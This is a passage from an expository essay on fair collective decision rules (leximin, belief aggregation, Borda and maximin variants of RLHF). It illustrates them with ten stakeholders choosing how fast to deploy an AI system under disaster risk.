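These are equal when q is about 0.27. Everyone then scores 0.603, the highest minimum that any draw among the three policies can achieve. AI researchers have developed algorithms that find such draws in larger problems. But this draw has about a 4.2% overall chance of disaster, roughly twice that of Staged, because leximin gives Fast some probability, despite its extra risk, to improve the tenth's prospects.

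Ex post leximin sees no benefit in the draw. To apply it, we extend the policy scale to the outcomes.

| | Disaster | Slow progress | Great gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cautious stakeholder | −10 | 1 | 1.11 |
| The tenth stakeholder | −0.5 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Lowest score | −10 | 0 | 1.11 |

The expected lowest score is 0.244 for Staged and 0 for both Hold and Fast. The value of a draw is again an average of these numbers, so no draw can beat Staged, and ex post leximin picks it outright.

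Ex ante leximin is also inconsistent over time. If the developer's draw selects Fast, the cautious stakeholders score 0, and a new draw would raise the lowest score to 0.603. If it selects Staged, the lowest score is 0.457, and a new draw would again raise it. Another draw is better under the rule whatever the result, so a developer who follows it never deploys anything. Fleurbaey lists Myerson among several theorists who have raised this objection.

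People's own judgements can change in a similar way. In a laboratory experiment that Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues report in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, the most common pattern was to choose the ex ante fair option before the uncertainty was resolved and switch to the ex post fair option afterwards. This may be inconsistency over time, but the researchers also suggest that people may be following moral rules instead of judging only by consequences. The experiment gives some support to both ideas of fairness but does not show which should prevail when they conflict.

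Epstein and Segal answer the objection by letting decisions depend on the past. Once Ann has won a fair toss, she and Ben no longer have equal claims, because Ben has already had his chance. After the toss, we evaluate each remaining option together with what would have happened if the toss had gone the other way.

They give an example with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The plan that maximises the product of expected utilities is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7. But once one person has won the health, keeping to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24, while giving both units of money to the loser gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A planner who considers only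 what is left to decide would therefore abandon the original plan.

If the coin had landed the other way, the utilities would have been 2 and 12. When we average these with the utilities under each option, the original plan gives 7 and 7, with a product of 49, and the new one gives 6 and 7.5, with a product of 45. The planner therefore keeps the original plan.

The same method works for the ten stakeholders. If the developer planned to draw again whenever the first draw selected Fast, the overall chance of choosing Fast would fall to about 7%, and the tenth's expected score would fall from 0.603 to 0.496. Under leximin, it is therefore better to accept Fast when the draw selects it. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, also argues that collective decisions should take account of the past. Hammond instead defended the ex post approach by requiring decisions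 to be consistent over time and to depend only on what can still happen.

Epstein and Segal's answer stops the endless redrawing, but it requires someone to decide which past chances count. Harsanyi asked in 1975 why an official lottery should be fairer than the lottery of birth and personal history, which has already distributed talents and health. Epstein and Segal agree that natural and artificial lotteries can serve the same purpose, but their model has no rule for when to start counting. If we start before birth, the tenth stakeholder's illness may be the result of a lottery this person already lost. The method can then give the tenth less weight than the others, because the tenth had a chance of a better life. Most people would probably find that a poor reason to discount a sick person's needs.

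### Disasters that strike everyone

In the running example, disaster gives all ten stakeholders a utility of 0. This outcome is terrible but perfectly equal, so a concern for equality ex post gives no additional reason to avoid it. That concern can even favour the policy with the highest chance of disaster, because only slow progress leaves the tenth stakeholder worse off than the others.

For the power mean with p = −1, the equally distributed equivalent is 0.805 under slow progress, 0 under disaster and 1 under great gain. Fleurbaey's criterion then gives Staged 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.805 = 0.867 and Fast 0.90, so it picks Fast, whereas the same power mean applied to expected utilities picks Staged. As p falls, Fleurbaey's criterion switches to Fast at about −0.27, compared with about −1.66 when the mean is applied to expected utilities, so a much milder aversion to inequality is enough to choose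 Fast.

Many people have the opposite intuition about disasters. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney noted that they would accept a higher chance of some deaths to avoid many deaths at once, even if the expected number is the same. He also proposed a principle of risk equity, which favours spreading the risk of death evenly. Fleurbaey uses a two-person example to show how these ideas conflict.

| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
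|---|---|---|---|
| One person is certain to die | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each faces a separate 50% risk | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both face the same 50% risk | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each move down a row lowers the chance of exactly one death by 0.5 and raises the chances of no deaths and of two deaths by 0.25 each. Risk equity favours the separate risks over one person's certain death. A rule that maximises the expected value of some function of the number of deaths must then also favour the shared risk over the separate ones, because the probabilities change by the same amounts. Such a rule therefore prefers a 50% chance that both people die to the certain death of one, which is the opposite of avoiding catastrophe.

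Fleurbaey accepts this result. A shared risk leaves a 50% chance that nobody dies, compared with 25% for separate risks. He thinks avoiding catastrophes above all else seems attractive mainly because a catastrophe for one generation might threaten the existence of later ones, and his model already covers everyone affected, including future generations if necessary.

This defence is reasonable for a group that contains everyone affected, but a developer's list of stakeholders may leave some of them out. Fleurbaey's model also has a fixed population, so it does not cover a disaster that prevents people from being born. Adding future people to the list would not always help, because leximin on the outcome scale would still pick Fast, both ex ante and ex post, no matter how many of them were as cautious as the nine.

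## What if stakeholders disagree about the probabilities?

The ten stakeholders have so far agreed that Fast has a 10% chance of disaster and Staged a 2% chance. They disagreed only about values, meaning how good slow progress is compared with disaster and great gain. Real stakeholders also disagree about facts, such as how likely a policy is to end in disaster, and we can't tell from a person's favourite policy which kind of disagreement is behind it. The tenth stakeholder gives slow progress a utility of only 0.3 and so prefers Fast to Hold. A cautious stakeholder who gives slow progress a utility of 0.99 would also prefer Fast if she thought its chance of disaster was 0.5%, because its expected utility would then be 0.995.

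Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analyses the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question about how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The answers from the 241 language models that Kauk asked were much closer together, with a median of 10%. They can't settle the disagreement, though, because the models probably repeat what people have written, including the results of such surveys.

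A later round of the same survey, from December 2024, found a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied.

Differences of this size matter for the ten stakeholders. Suppose that they all accept the same estimate of Fast's chance of disaster, that Staged's chance of disaster is always a fifth of that estimate, and that Staged's chance of slow progress stays at 0.58. The totals below use utilities scaled over outcomes.

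| Fast's chance of disaster | Hold | Staged | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.21 | 9.44 | **9.50** |
| 10% | 9.21 | **9.34** | 9.00 |
| 18% | 9.21 | 9.18 | 8.20 |

The survey question covers all future AI, so its answers are not estimates for any one policy. If we used them as such anyway, the sum rule would pick a different policy for each of the 2023 median, the 2024 median and the 2024 mean. Leximin is much less sensitive here and picks Fast until the shared estimate exceeds about 51%.

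### Why one collective probability conflicts with the Pareto principle

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. To drop that assumption, economists use a theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954. In this theory, an option gives an outcome in each possible state of the world, and a person ranks options by expected utility, using her own beliefs about how probable each state is.

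In 1995, Philippe Mongin proved that Harsanyi's result fails when stakeholders disagree about the probabilities. According to the summary in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020), if the collective also maximises expected utility using its own beliefs, the Pareto principle forces it to copy one person's preferences, unless everyone has the same beliefs or the same utilities.

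The problem can arise with only two people. Suppose a new AI system will be either controllable or uncontrollable. Ann puts the probability that it is controllable at 0.9, and Ben puts it at 0.1. The collective uses a single probability, q.

Ann can have either a ticket that is worth 1 to her if the system is controllable and 0 otherwise, or a certain benefit worth 0.8. She prefers the ticket, and Ben doesn't care what she gets. The strong Pareto principle therefore requires the collective to prefer the ticket too, so its probability q that the system is controllable must be above 0.8. Ben then gets a choice between a ticket of the same kind and a certain benefit worth 0.2. He prefers the certain benefit, and Ann doesn't care what he gets, so q must be below 0.2. No q meets both requirements, so the collective can avoid the contradiction only by giving one person's utility no weight, which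 makes the other a dictator.

Letting people give ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers only sometimes avoids this problem. Suppose Ann thinks Fast's chance of disaster is between 1% and 10%, and Ben thinks it is between 5% and 20%. If each finds every probability in their range equally plausible, the collective can respect both people by using only probabilities between 5% and 10%. But people usually find some values more plausible than others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that the collective must then ignore someone unless at least one probability is among the most plausible for everybody. If Ann finds 6% most plausible and Ben finds 7% most plausible, the collective must ignore one of them even though their ranges overlap. The proof uses utilities without upper or lower limits, so it doesn't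 apply directly to scores between 0 and 1.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin himself responded by questioning the Pareto principle, because people can agree on an option for incompatible reasons. Suppose Ann and Ben each run a laboratory with its own method for controlling AI systems, and a test will show that exactly one of the two methods works. They can share a joint project equally, or give all of it to the person whose method passes.

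| Utilities (Ann, Ben) | Ann's method works | Ben's method works |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Equal shares | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Each stakeholder is 90% sure of their own method, so each expects 0.9 from the gamble and 0.6 from sharing, and both want the gamble. Their expected utilities from the gamble add up to 1.8, but it gives a total of 1 whatever happens, which is less than the 1.2 from sharing.

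If both accepted the same probability q that Ann's method works, the sum rule would reject the gamble because its total expected utility is 1, compared with 1.2 for the alternative. Leximin would also reject it, whether applied to expected utilities, because the lower of q and 1 − q is at most 0.5, or to final utilities, because one of them always ends up with 0. Both prefer the gamble only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the test.

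Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". A supporter of the Pareto principle could reply that Ann and Ben are adults who understand the bet, and that nobody else is affected. This is a good reason to let two people bet their own money, but a weaker reason for an AI system to choose the gamble for them, since the system is supposed to promote their interests and it is certain beforehand that the gamble will produce a smaller total.

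An option fails one test for harmful bets if no single belief would make everyone prefer it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed this test in 2014 under the name no-betting Pareto dominance. Ann would prefer the gamble only if q were above 0.6, and Ben only if it were below 0.4, so the gamble fails. If equal shares were worth only 0.45 to each of them, a belief of 0.5 would make both prefer the gamble, so it would pass and their agreement would count, even though their actual beliefs were just as far apart.

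### Building a collective belief

In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler applied the Pareto principle only where everyone assigns the same probabilities to an option's outcomes. As Brandl explains, this restricted principle still makes the collective's utility a weighted sum of people's utilities. More surprisingly, it also makes the collective's belief a weighted combination of people's beliefs.

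The weights on utilities need not match the weights on beliefs, and the condition doesn't fix either set, so whoever chooses them gains most from this approach. A planner could give Ann three quarters of the weight on utilities and adopt her belief entirely. The gamble would then be worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.60 for equal shares.

Brandl removes that freedom. His rule averages everyone's beliefs with equal weight and adds up their utilities on the 0-to-1 scale. The most distinctive of his six axioms concerns a person who is indifferent to everything and then acquires preferences. If the collective was indifferent between two options and she comes to prefer one, the collective must prefer it too, provided that she and the collective agreed on each option's chances. Another axiom, adapted from Dhillon and Mertens, rules out weights that depend on people's preferences.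 His theorem requires at least three people and four outcomes.

For Ann and Ben, the average belief is 0.5, so the rule overrides both of them and chooses equal shares. For the ten stakeholders, an average estimate of Fast's risk below about 5.7% leads to Fast, one above about 16.6% leads to Hold, and one in between leads to Staged. People with extreme beliefs have the most influence on an average. If nine stakeholders put the risk at 10% and one cautious stakeholder puts it at 76% or more, the choice moves from Staged to Hold. She could also claim this belief without holding it, so people can lie about their beliefs as well as their utilities. The average also includes only people who care about the outcome, so it omits well-informed experts who have no stake in it.

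Averaging can also lose information. Brandl adapts an example from Mongin and Pivato with three horses in a race. One bet pays Ann and Ben $1 each if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and the other pays them $1 each if horse 3 wins. Ann learns privately that horse 1 can't run, and Ben learns privately that horse 2 can't. Each now gives horse 3 a probability of one half. The average is also one half, so the rule ranks the bets equally, although together they have enough information to conclude that horse 3 will win.

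Franz Dietrich's rule, which multiplies beliefs instead of adding them, handles this case correctly. Ann gives horse 1 a probability of zero and Ben does the same for horse 2, so both products are zero and horse 3 gets all the probability. This is sensible when people assign zero because of something they know. It would be disastrous with the AI researchers' answers, because at least one in twenty gave a risk of 0%, which would make the product for that risk zero whatever everyone else answered. Some researchers answered 100%, so the product for survival would also be zero, and the rule would produce no belief.

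The collective could instead keep several beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies this approach, with Pareto conditions that apply where people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes and differ only in beliefs. In the model that Nakamura starts from, the collective ranks one option above another only if the first does at least as well under every belief in the set. If the set of estimates for Fast runs from 5% to 20%, each of the three policies has the highest total somewhere in that range, so the collective can't rank any of them above another. Judging each policy by its lowest total over the set, as Alon and Gayer proposed in 2016, would favour Hold, whose lowest total is 9.21, compared with 9.14 for Staged and 8.00 for Fast. But this rule judges every policy by the most pessimistic estimate of its risk, however few people hold that estimate.

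### Letting people keep their own beliefs

Sprumont's later rule, from 2019, instead keeps the full Pareto principle and drops the requirement that the collective have a single belief. We calculate each person's expected utility on the 0-to-1 scale, using that person's own probabilities, and add the results. The gamble scores 1.8 and equal shares score 1.2, so Ann and Ben get their gamble. The drawback is that the collective prefers the gamble even though it would prefer equal shares if it knew that Ann's method worked, and also if it knew that Ben's did.

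This approach favours people who are overconfident about getting what they want. But it sometimes gives the same result as averaging beliefs. The ten stakeholders all score disaster 0 and great gain 1, and they agree about the chance of slow progress under each policy. A disagreement about the chance of disaster therefore changes the totals by the same amount under Sprumont's rule as under Brandl's.

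Leximin is more sensitive to people's own beliefs. If one cautious stakeholder thinks Fast has more than about a 43% chance of disaster, her expected utility for it falls below the tenth stakeholder's 0.574 for Staged. Leximin switches from Fast to Staged, even if the other nine still put the risk at 10%. One cautious person among many had no influence under leximin when probabilities were shared, but she can gain a great deal by being pessimistic when each person's own probabilities are used.

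An AI system that makes a series of decisions can also settle people's bets. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed correctly, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it.

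A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't follow this plan. Once it sees the cake, it gives Alice everything only if she has more than two thirds of the weight, and it would then do so for a green cake as well. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, by each person's own beliefs, only if the weights change over time. At each point, a person's weight is proportional to

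wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations so far),

where wᵢ is the starting weight and Pᵢ is the probability that the person's original beliefs gave to those observations, given what the system had done. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so Alice gets it all.

Influence therefore moves to the people who predict best. Suppose a pessimist assigns a probability of 0.5 to a serious AI incident each year, and an optimist assigns 0.1. After three years without an incident, the optimist's weight is 0.9³/0.5³, or about 5.8 times the pessimist's. If there had been an incident in the first year, the pessimist would have had five times the optimist's weight at the end of that year.

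Critch and Russell assume that people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. That seems realistic for AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked together in April and May 2023 to find the source of their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other.

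The shift in weights is much harder to defend as fair than as a deal. A patient who makes a bad forecast needs treatment as much as before, but the system would give less weight to providing it. Critch and Russell are mainly concerned with getting parties to cooperate, including rival nations that might otherwise race to build separate AI systems. For that purpose, it helps if everyone finds the plan attractive in advance, even if their reasons conflict. Critch and Russell note that the parties would also have to honour the agreement after some had lost their bets.

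Extinction is especially difficult for this method because someone who correctly predicts it can't use the extra influence afterwards. The system has to rely on earlier evidence. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before one killed more than 10% of the world's population. Such warnings could also shift the weights early enough to matter. But a pessimist who expects a sudden disaster after years of normal operation makes the same predictions for those years as an optimist, so gains no weight before the disaster.

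### Does accepting a personal risk mean accepting a risk of extinction?

Even if people agreed on the probability of extinction, we would still need to know how much of that risk they would accept. The risks they take with their own lives may not tell us this. A patient who would accept a 10% chance of dying for a cure might refuse a policy with a 10% chance of killing everyone, even though the personal risk is the same.

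The inference works only if the patient cares about nothing beyond their own survival. A patient who might die during an operation can still hope that their children will live and their work will continue. Extinction removes those hopes, and it affects people who never agreed to the gamble. A shared 10% risk of extinction is no more dangerous to each person than an independent 10% risk of death, but it could end humanity, whereas independent risks would kill about 800 million of eight billion people.

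People seem to treat risks to themselves differently from risks to society. Most of Cooper and colleagues' participants would have risked their own lives to escape serious health problems, but some refused every policy that might cause deaths in society.

In economic models, the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on how much the possible gains are worth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth. With what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if some risk remained. The result can reverse if utility has no upper limit. If extinction has a utility of 0, life today 0.9 and unlimited wealth at most 1, no amount of growth justifies a risk of extinction above 10%, but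 without that limit, enough growth could justify almost any risk short of certainty. A person's choices about ordinary medical or financial risks are weak evidence of whether they see such a limit to the value of humanity's future.

If the tenth stakeholder's utility of 0.3 for slow progress came from questions about their own death, and they consider extinction worse, 0.3 is too low on a scale that starts at extinction. For example, if their own death lies halfway between extinction and great gain, slow progress is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 on that scale, and the largest risk of extinction they would accept to avoid it is 35% instead of 70%. If their own death were worth more than about 0.8, slow progress would be worth more than 0.86, and leximin would choose Staged instead of Fast.

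## How have these rules been used in training AI systems?

The calculations so far used utilities that someone could measure by asking people about gambles, but developers who train language models rarely have such numbers. They usually have records of which of two answers people preferred, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these records into a collective ranking without measuring anyone's utility.

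The reward model in RLHF usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z is

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))),

where r(y) and r(z) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. When they then train the language model on these scores, they add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If raters disagree, the scores are a compromise between them, and we can work out which voting rule produces it.

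### The Borda rule

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, derive the rule for an ideal case in which developers know exactly what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, and the reward model can give every answer its own score. The reward model then ranks answers by their Borda scores, where an answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

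If an answer's average predicted win rate is below its actual win rate, raising its score improves the model's fit, and if the predicted rate is too high, lowering the score does. At the best fit, the two rates are therefore equal for every answer. A higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

Suppose a developer asked the ten stakeholders to compare Hold, Staged and Fast in pairs, and each always chose the policy they preferred. Nine prefer Hold to either alternative, so its Borda score is 0.9. Staged gets one of the ten votes when compared with Hold and nine when compared with Fast, for an average share of 0.5. Fast scores 0.1. The Borda rule therefore picks Hold, while on the outcome scale the sum rule picks Staged and leximin picks Fast.

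The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable against many alternatives, so it can rank a bland answer above one that a narrow majority likes better. The result also depends on which alternatives people see. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A ranks first with a score of 0.6. Adding a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B leaves A's score at 0.6. But B beats A with 40% of people and the paraphrase with everyone, which averages 0.7, so B now ranks first. The choice of reference set affects normalised utilities in much the same way. Procaccia and colleagues reduce the problem by giving less weight to answers that resemble others, but developers then have to decide how to measure resemblance.

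In practice, a reward model can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Ge and colleagues proved that this constraint can lead to violations of the Pareto principle, which the sum rule and leximin both respect. When an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, the weights that best fit all the comparisons together may rank answer z above answer y even though every rater prefers y. Many developers also replace raters' individual choices with the majority's choice before they fit the model. This leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

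Training can then make the language model almost always give an answer that only a small majority prefers. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, their scores differ by ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04. According to a formula from Halpern and colleagues, the ideal trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score / penalty weight). If the original model gave each answer half the time and the penalty weight is 0.01, the trained model gives the more popular answer about 98% of the time.

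### What pairwise votes leave out

A comparison shows which option a person prefers, but not by how much. On the outcome scale, the nine cautious stakeholders each lose 0.016 when the policy changes from Hold to Staged, and the tenth gains 0.274, so Staged has the higher total. If the nine each lost 0.5 instead, Hold would have the higher total. The vote is nine to one for Hold in both cases.

People's mistakes give some information about how strong their preferences are, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose each of the ten stakeholders chooses a policy with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so that a higher β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, a cautious stakeholder picks Hold over Staged only 52% of the time, while the tenth picks Staged 80% of the time. The Borda scores are 0.530 for Staged, 0.521 for Hold and 0.448 for Fast, so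 Staged wins, as it does under the sum rule. The method gets closer to counting votes as people choose more consistently, and with β = 10, Hold wins by 0.566 to 0.561.

No amount of data on vote shares fully solves this problem. Halpern and colleagues explain that, even with only two answers, two populations can produce identical vote shares but different total utilities unless the probability of choosing an answer is a linear function of its advantage in utility. The Bradley–Terry formula is close to linear for small differences but flattens for large ones, so someone with a very large stake adds little more to the vote than someone with a large one.

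Gölz and colleagues proved limits on how far the Borda winner's total utility can fall below the best possible total when everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the best total is larger by a factor that grows at least as fast as β and at most as fast as β². If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a factor below about β/2 when β is large.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit. It is named after John Nash's equilibrium for games, not the Nash product. The method looks for a way of answering, which may be partly random, that no other way would beat in an average vote. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, it gives each answer a third of the time. If one option beats every other, it always picks that one, so if the ten stakeholders answered consistently, it would pick Hold, as the Borda rule does.

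Leximin needs information that a single comparison per person can't provide. Suppose answer y gives everyone a utility of 2, while z gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but leximin and the Nash product favour y. In a vote, people split evenly between y and z, as they would if nobody cared which answer they got. A second comparison from each person helps distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Someone with a strong preference will probably choose consistently when asked a similar question, whereas an indifferent person's second choice is unrelated to the first.

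According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, under some conditions on how preferences depend on an answer's features. A developer could then apply any of the rules. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also work, and the time a rater takes to decide may show how strongly they feel. These changes take less effort than interviewing people about gambles.

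### Maximising the lowest group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced maximin to RLHF in 2024 with a method called MaxMin-RLHF. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), developers using this method sort raters into groups, by known membership or with a clustering algorithm, and fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. They then train the language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' average rewards, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

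This is maximin applied ex ante, because the average covers many questions and possible answers. A group may get bad answers to some questions if it gets good ones to others. Within each group, the reward model still combines members' preferences in the usual way, so a person who disagrees with their own group gets no protection.

The comparisons don't put the groups' rewards on a common scale, so a developer who wants to maximise the lowest reward must choose how to normalise them, as with utilities from gambles. For example, if one group's members answer consistently and another's waver, the first group's rewards will be more spread out, even if both groups care equally about the answers.

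In the same year, Zhong and colleagues considered policies that maximise other welfare objectives, either the Nash product or the lowest reward, according to *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024).

Training a separate reward model for each group also requires enough data from each group. Mukherjee and colleagues tested what happens when the minority supplies only a small share of the comparisons. In one test, GPT-2, a small language model, continued the openings of film reviews. The majority valued short reviews, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to shortness. In the other, a model solved school mathematics problems. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations.

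The paper's own method, SharedRep-RLHF, is also meant to raise the reward of the worst-off group. It uses everyone's comparisons to learn a set of traits, such as brevity, and then learns how much weight each group gives to each trait. The table shows the minority's average score, where higher is better. For the last row, the training used the groups' true scores instead of estimates.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
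|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | **0.317** | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |
| True scores known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

For film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority steadily worse as its share of the data fell. In mathematics, its results did not decline steadily, and it did better than SharedRep-RLHF when the minority supplied 15% or 20% of the data. Pooling the data seems to help most when a group is very small, but only if it shares some preferences with the others.

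These groups were simulated, with preferences generated by formulas that the researchers wrote. Still, the tests show a practical weakness of maximin. Its choice depends entirely on the group with the lowest reward, which may be the one developers know least about. An error in a small group's estimated reward has a limited effect on a sum weighted by group size but can completely change a maximin choice.

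Even finding the worst-off group takes data. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how many comparisons are enough to identify it. They find that when the groups are clearly different, the number grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next in how varied their ideal answers are. Halving the gap multiplies the number by 16, as long as the groups remain clearly different.

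### Giving each favourite a share of the answers

The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* doesn't require information about which group a rater belongs to. It aims to give each answer a probability close to the share of people who rank it first, but pairwise comparisons don't reveal that share. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair ties. If half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair ties again, but B is now the favourite of half the raters instead of none. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF can match a random dictatorship, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

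The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* instead uses upper limits on the share of people who could rank each answer first. If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, at most 10% can rank B first. The method finds the lowest such limit for each answer and sets the answer's probability in proportion to it. For the ten stakeholders, the limits are 0.9 for Hold and 0.1 each for Staged and Fast. They add up to 1.1, so the probabilities are about 0.82 for Hold and 0.09 for each of the others. Staged gets a nonzero probability although nobody ranks it first, because the comparisons can't rule out that one person does.

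The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people would prefer the recommended film to one picked at random, and how close the least well-represented favourite came to its proportional share.

| Method | Preferred to a random film | Lowest fraction of a proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 60% | 0.49 |

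A setting in the method lets developers move gradually between these results. The researchers also trained a language model with three billion parameters. On made-up questions about favourite colours, the proportional method again won fewer comparisons than a standard alternative to RLHF (62% against 86%), but its lowest fraction was 0.09 instead of 0. On general questions, where people might prefer different styles of answer, it won 84% of comparisons to the standard method's 85%, and its lowest fraction was 0.50 instead of 0.38. Representation improved there with almost no loss in comparisons won, but another language model supplied the comparisons in place of human raters.

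A proportional lottery makes sense for a model that answers thousands of similar questions, because every group gets its favourite answer some of the time. It makes less sense for a single decision about how fast to deploy a system, because any of the ten stakeholders who lost the draw would have no later turn. The method also ignores people's second choices, so a compromise gains no advantage from being acceptable to everyone.

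### Comparing policies without a utility scale

Many AI systems make a series of decisions, each affecting the options available later. Alamdari and colleagues study how to choose one policy for such a system when people have different rewards. Observing a person's best policy doesn't reveal the zero or unit of that person's utility scale, so the researchers replace utility with a rank that depends on neither. A policy's rank for a person is the share of all possible policies that the person finds no better than it. Sprumont's alternative scale for leximin used the same idea.

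To calculate the shares, they describe each policy by how often it leads to each situation and takes each action there. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies form a solid with flat sides. A person's expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the policies that the person finds no better than a given one lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid. The share of these policies is the volume on that side divided by the total volume.

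The max-quantile rule makes the lowest share as high as possible. The algorithm tries a share, works out the expected reward each person needs to reach it, and checks whether any policy meets everyone's requirement. If one does, it tries a higher share, and if none does, it tries a lower one. The policy at the shape's centre of gravity always gives every person a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many people there are and however much they disagree, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

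We can apply the rule to all possible draws among Hold, Staged and Fast. The best draw gives Staged a probability of about 0.855 and Fast about 0.145, and everyone finds it at least as good as about 60% of the possible draws. Its overall chance of disaster is 3.2%, compared with 4.2% for the draw that leximin chose on the 0-to-1 policy scale. The result no longer depends on people's units, but it still depends on the set of possible policies, since adding Rush would change the possible draws and everyone's shares.

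Alamdari and colleagues compared several rules in a simulation of five warehouses. Each warehouse could be normal, be at risk or have an incident, and the system could inspect only one at a time. The simulated people cared about different warehouses. The researchers multiplied each person's losses from incidents by a random factor, then converted everyone's results to a 0-to-1 scale. In the table, a Gini index of 0 means perfect equality, and a higher Nash score (the nth root of the product of n people's scores) is better.

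| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Nash score, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Nash score, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Leximin | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda | 0.023 | **0.536** | 0.103 | **0.680** |
| Max-quantile | **0.019** | **0.536** | **0.063** | 0.647 |

Leximin did surprisingly badly for a rule meant to protect the worst off. With ten people, its results were slightly less equal than those of the sum rule. This is probably because both rules used the rewards before the researchers normalised them. The rewards were losses, so a larger random factor gave a person more weight in the sum and made that person look worse off under leximin. The test is good evidence against using either rule on arbitrary scales, but it doesn't compare max-quantile with relative utilitarianism or relative leximin, which would have removed the random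 factors first.

### Computing a leximin lottery

A system may have too many possible policies for developers to list them all and compare the lowest score any stakeholder gets under each. Finding the policy with the highest sum is often easier. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use a program that maximises sums to find a lottery that is best under leximin applied to expected utilities.

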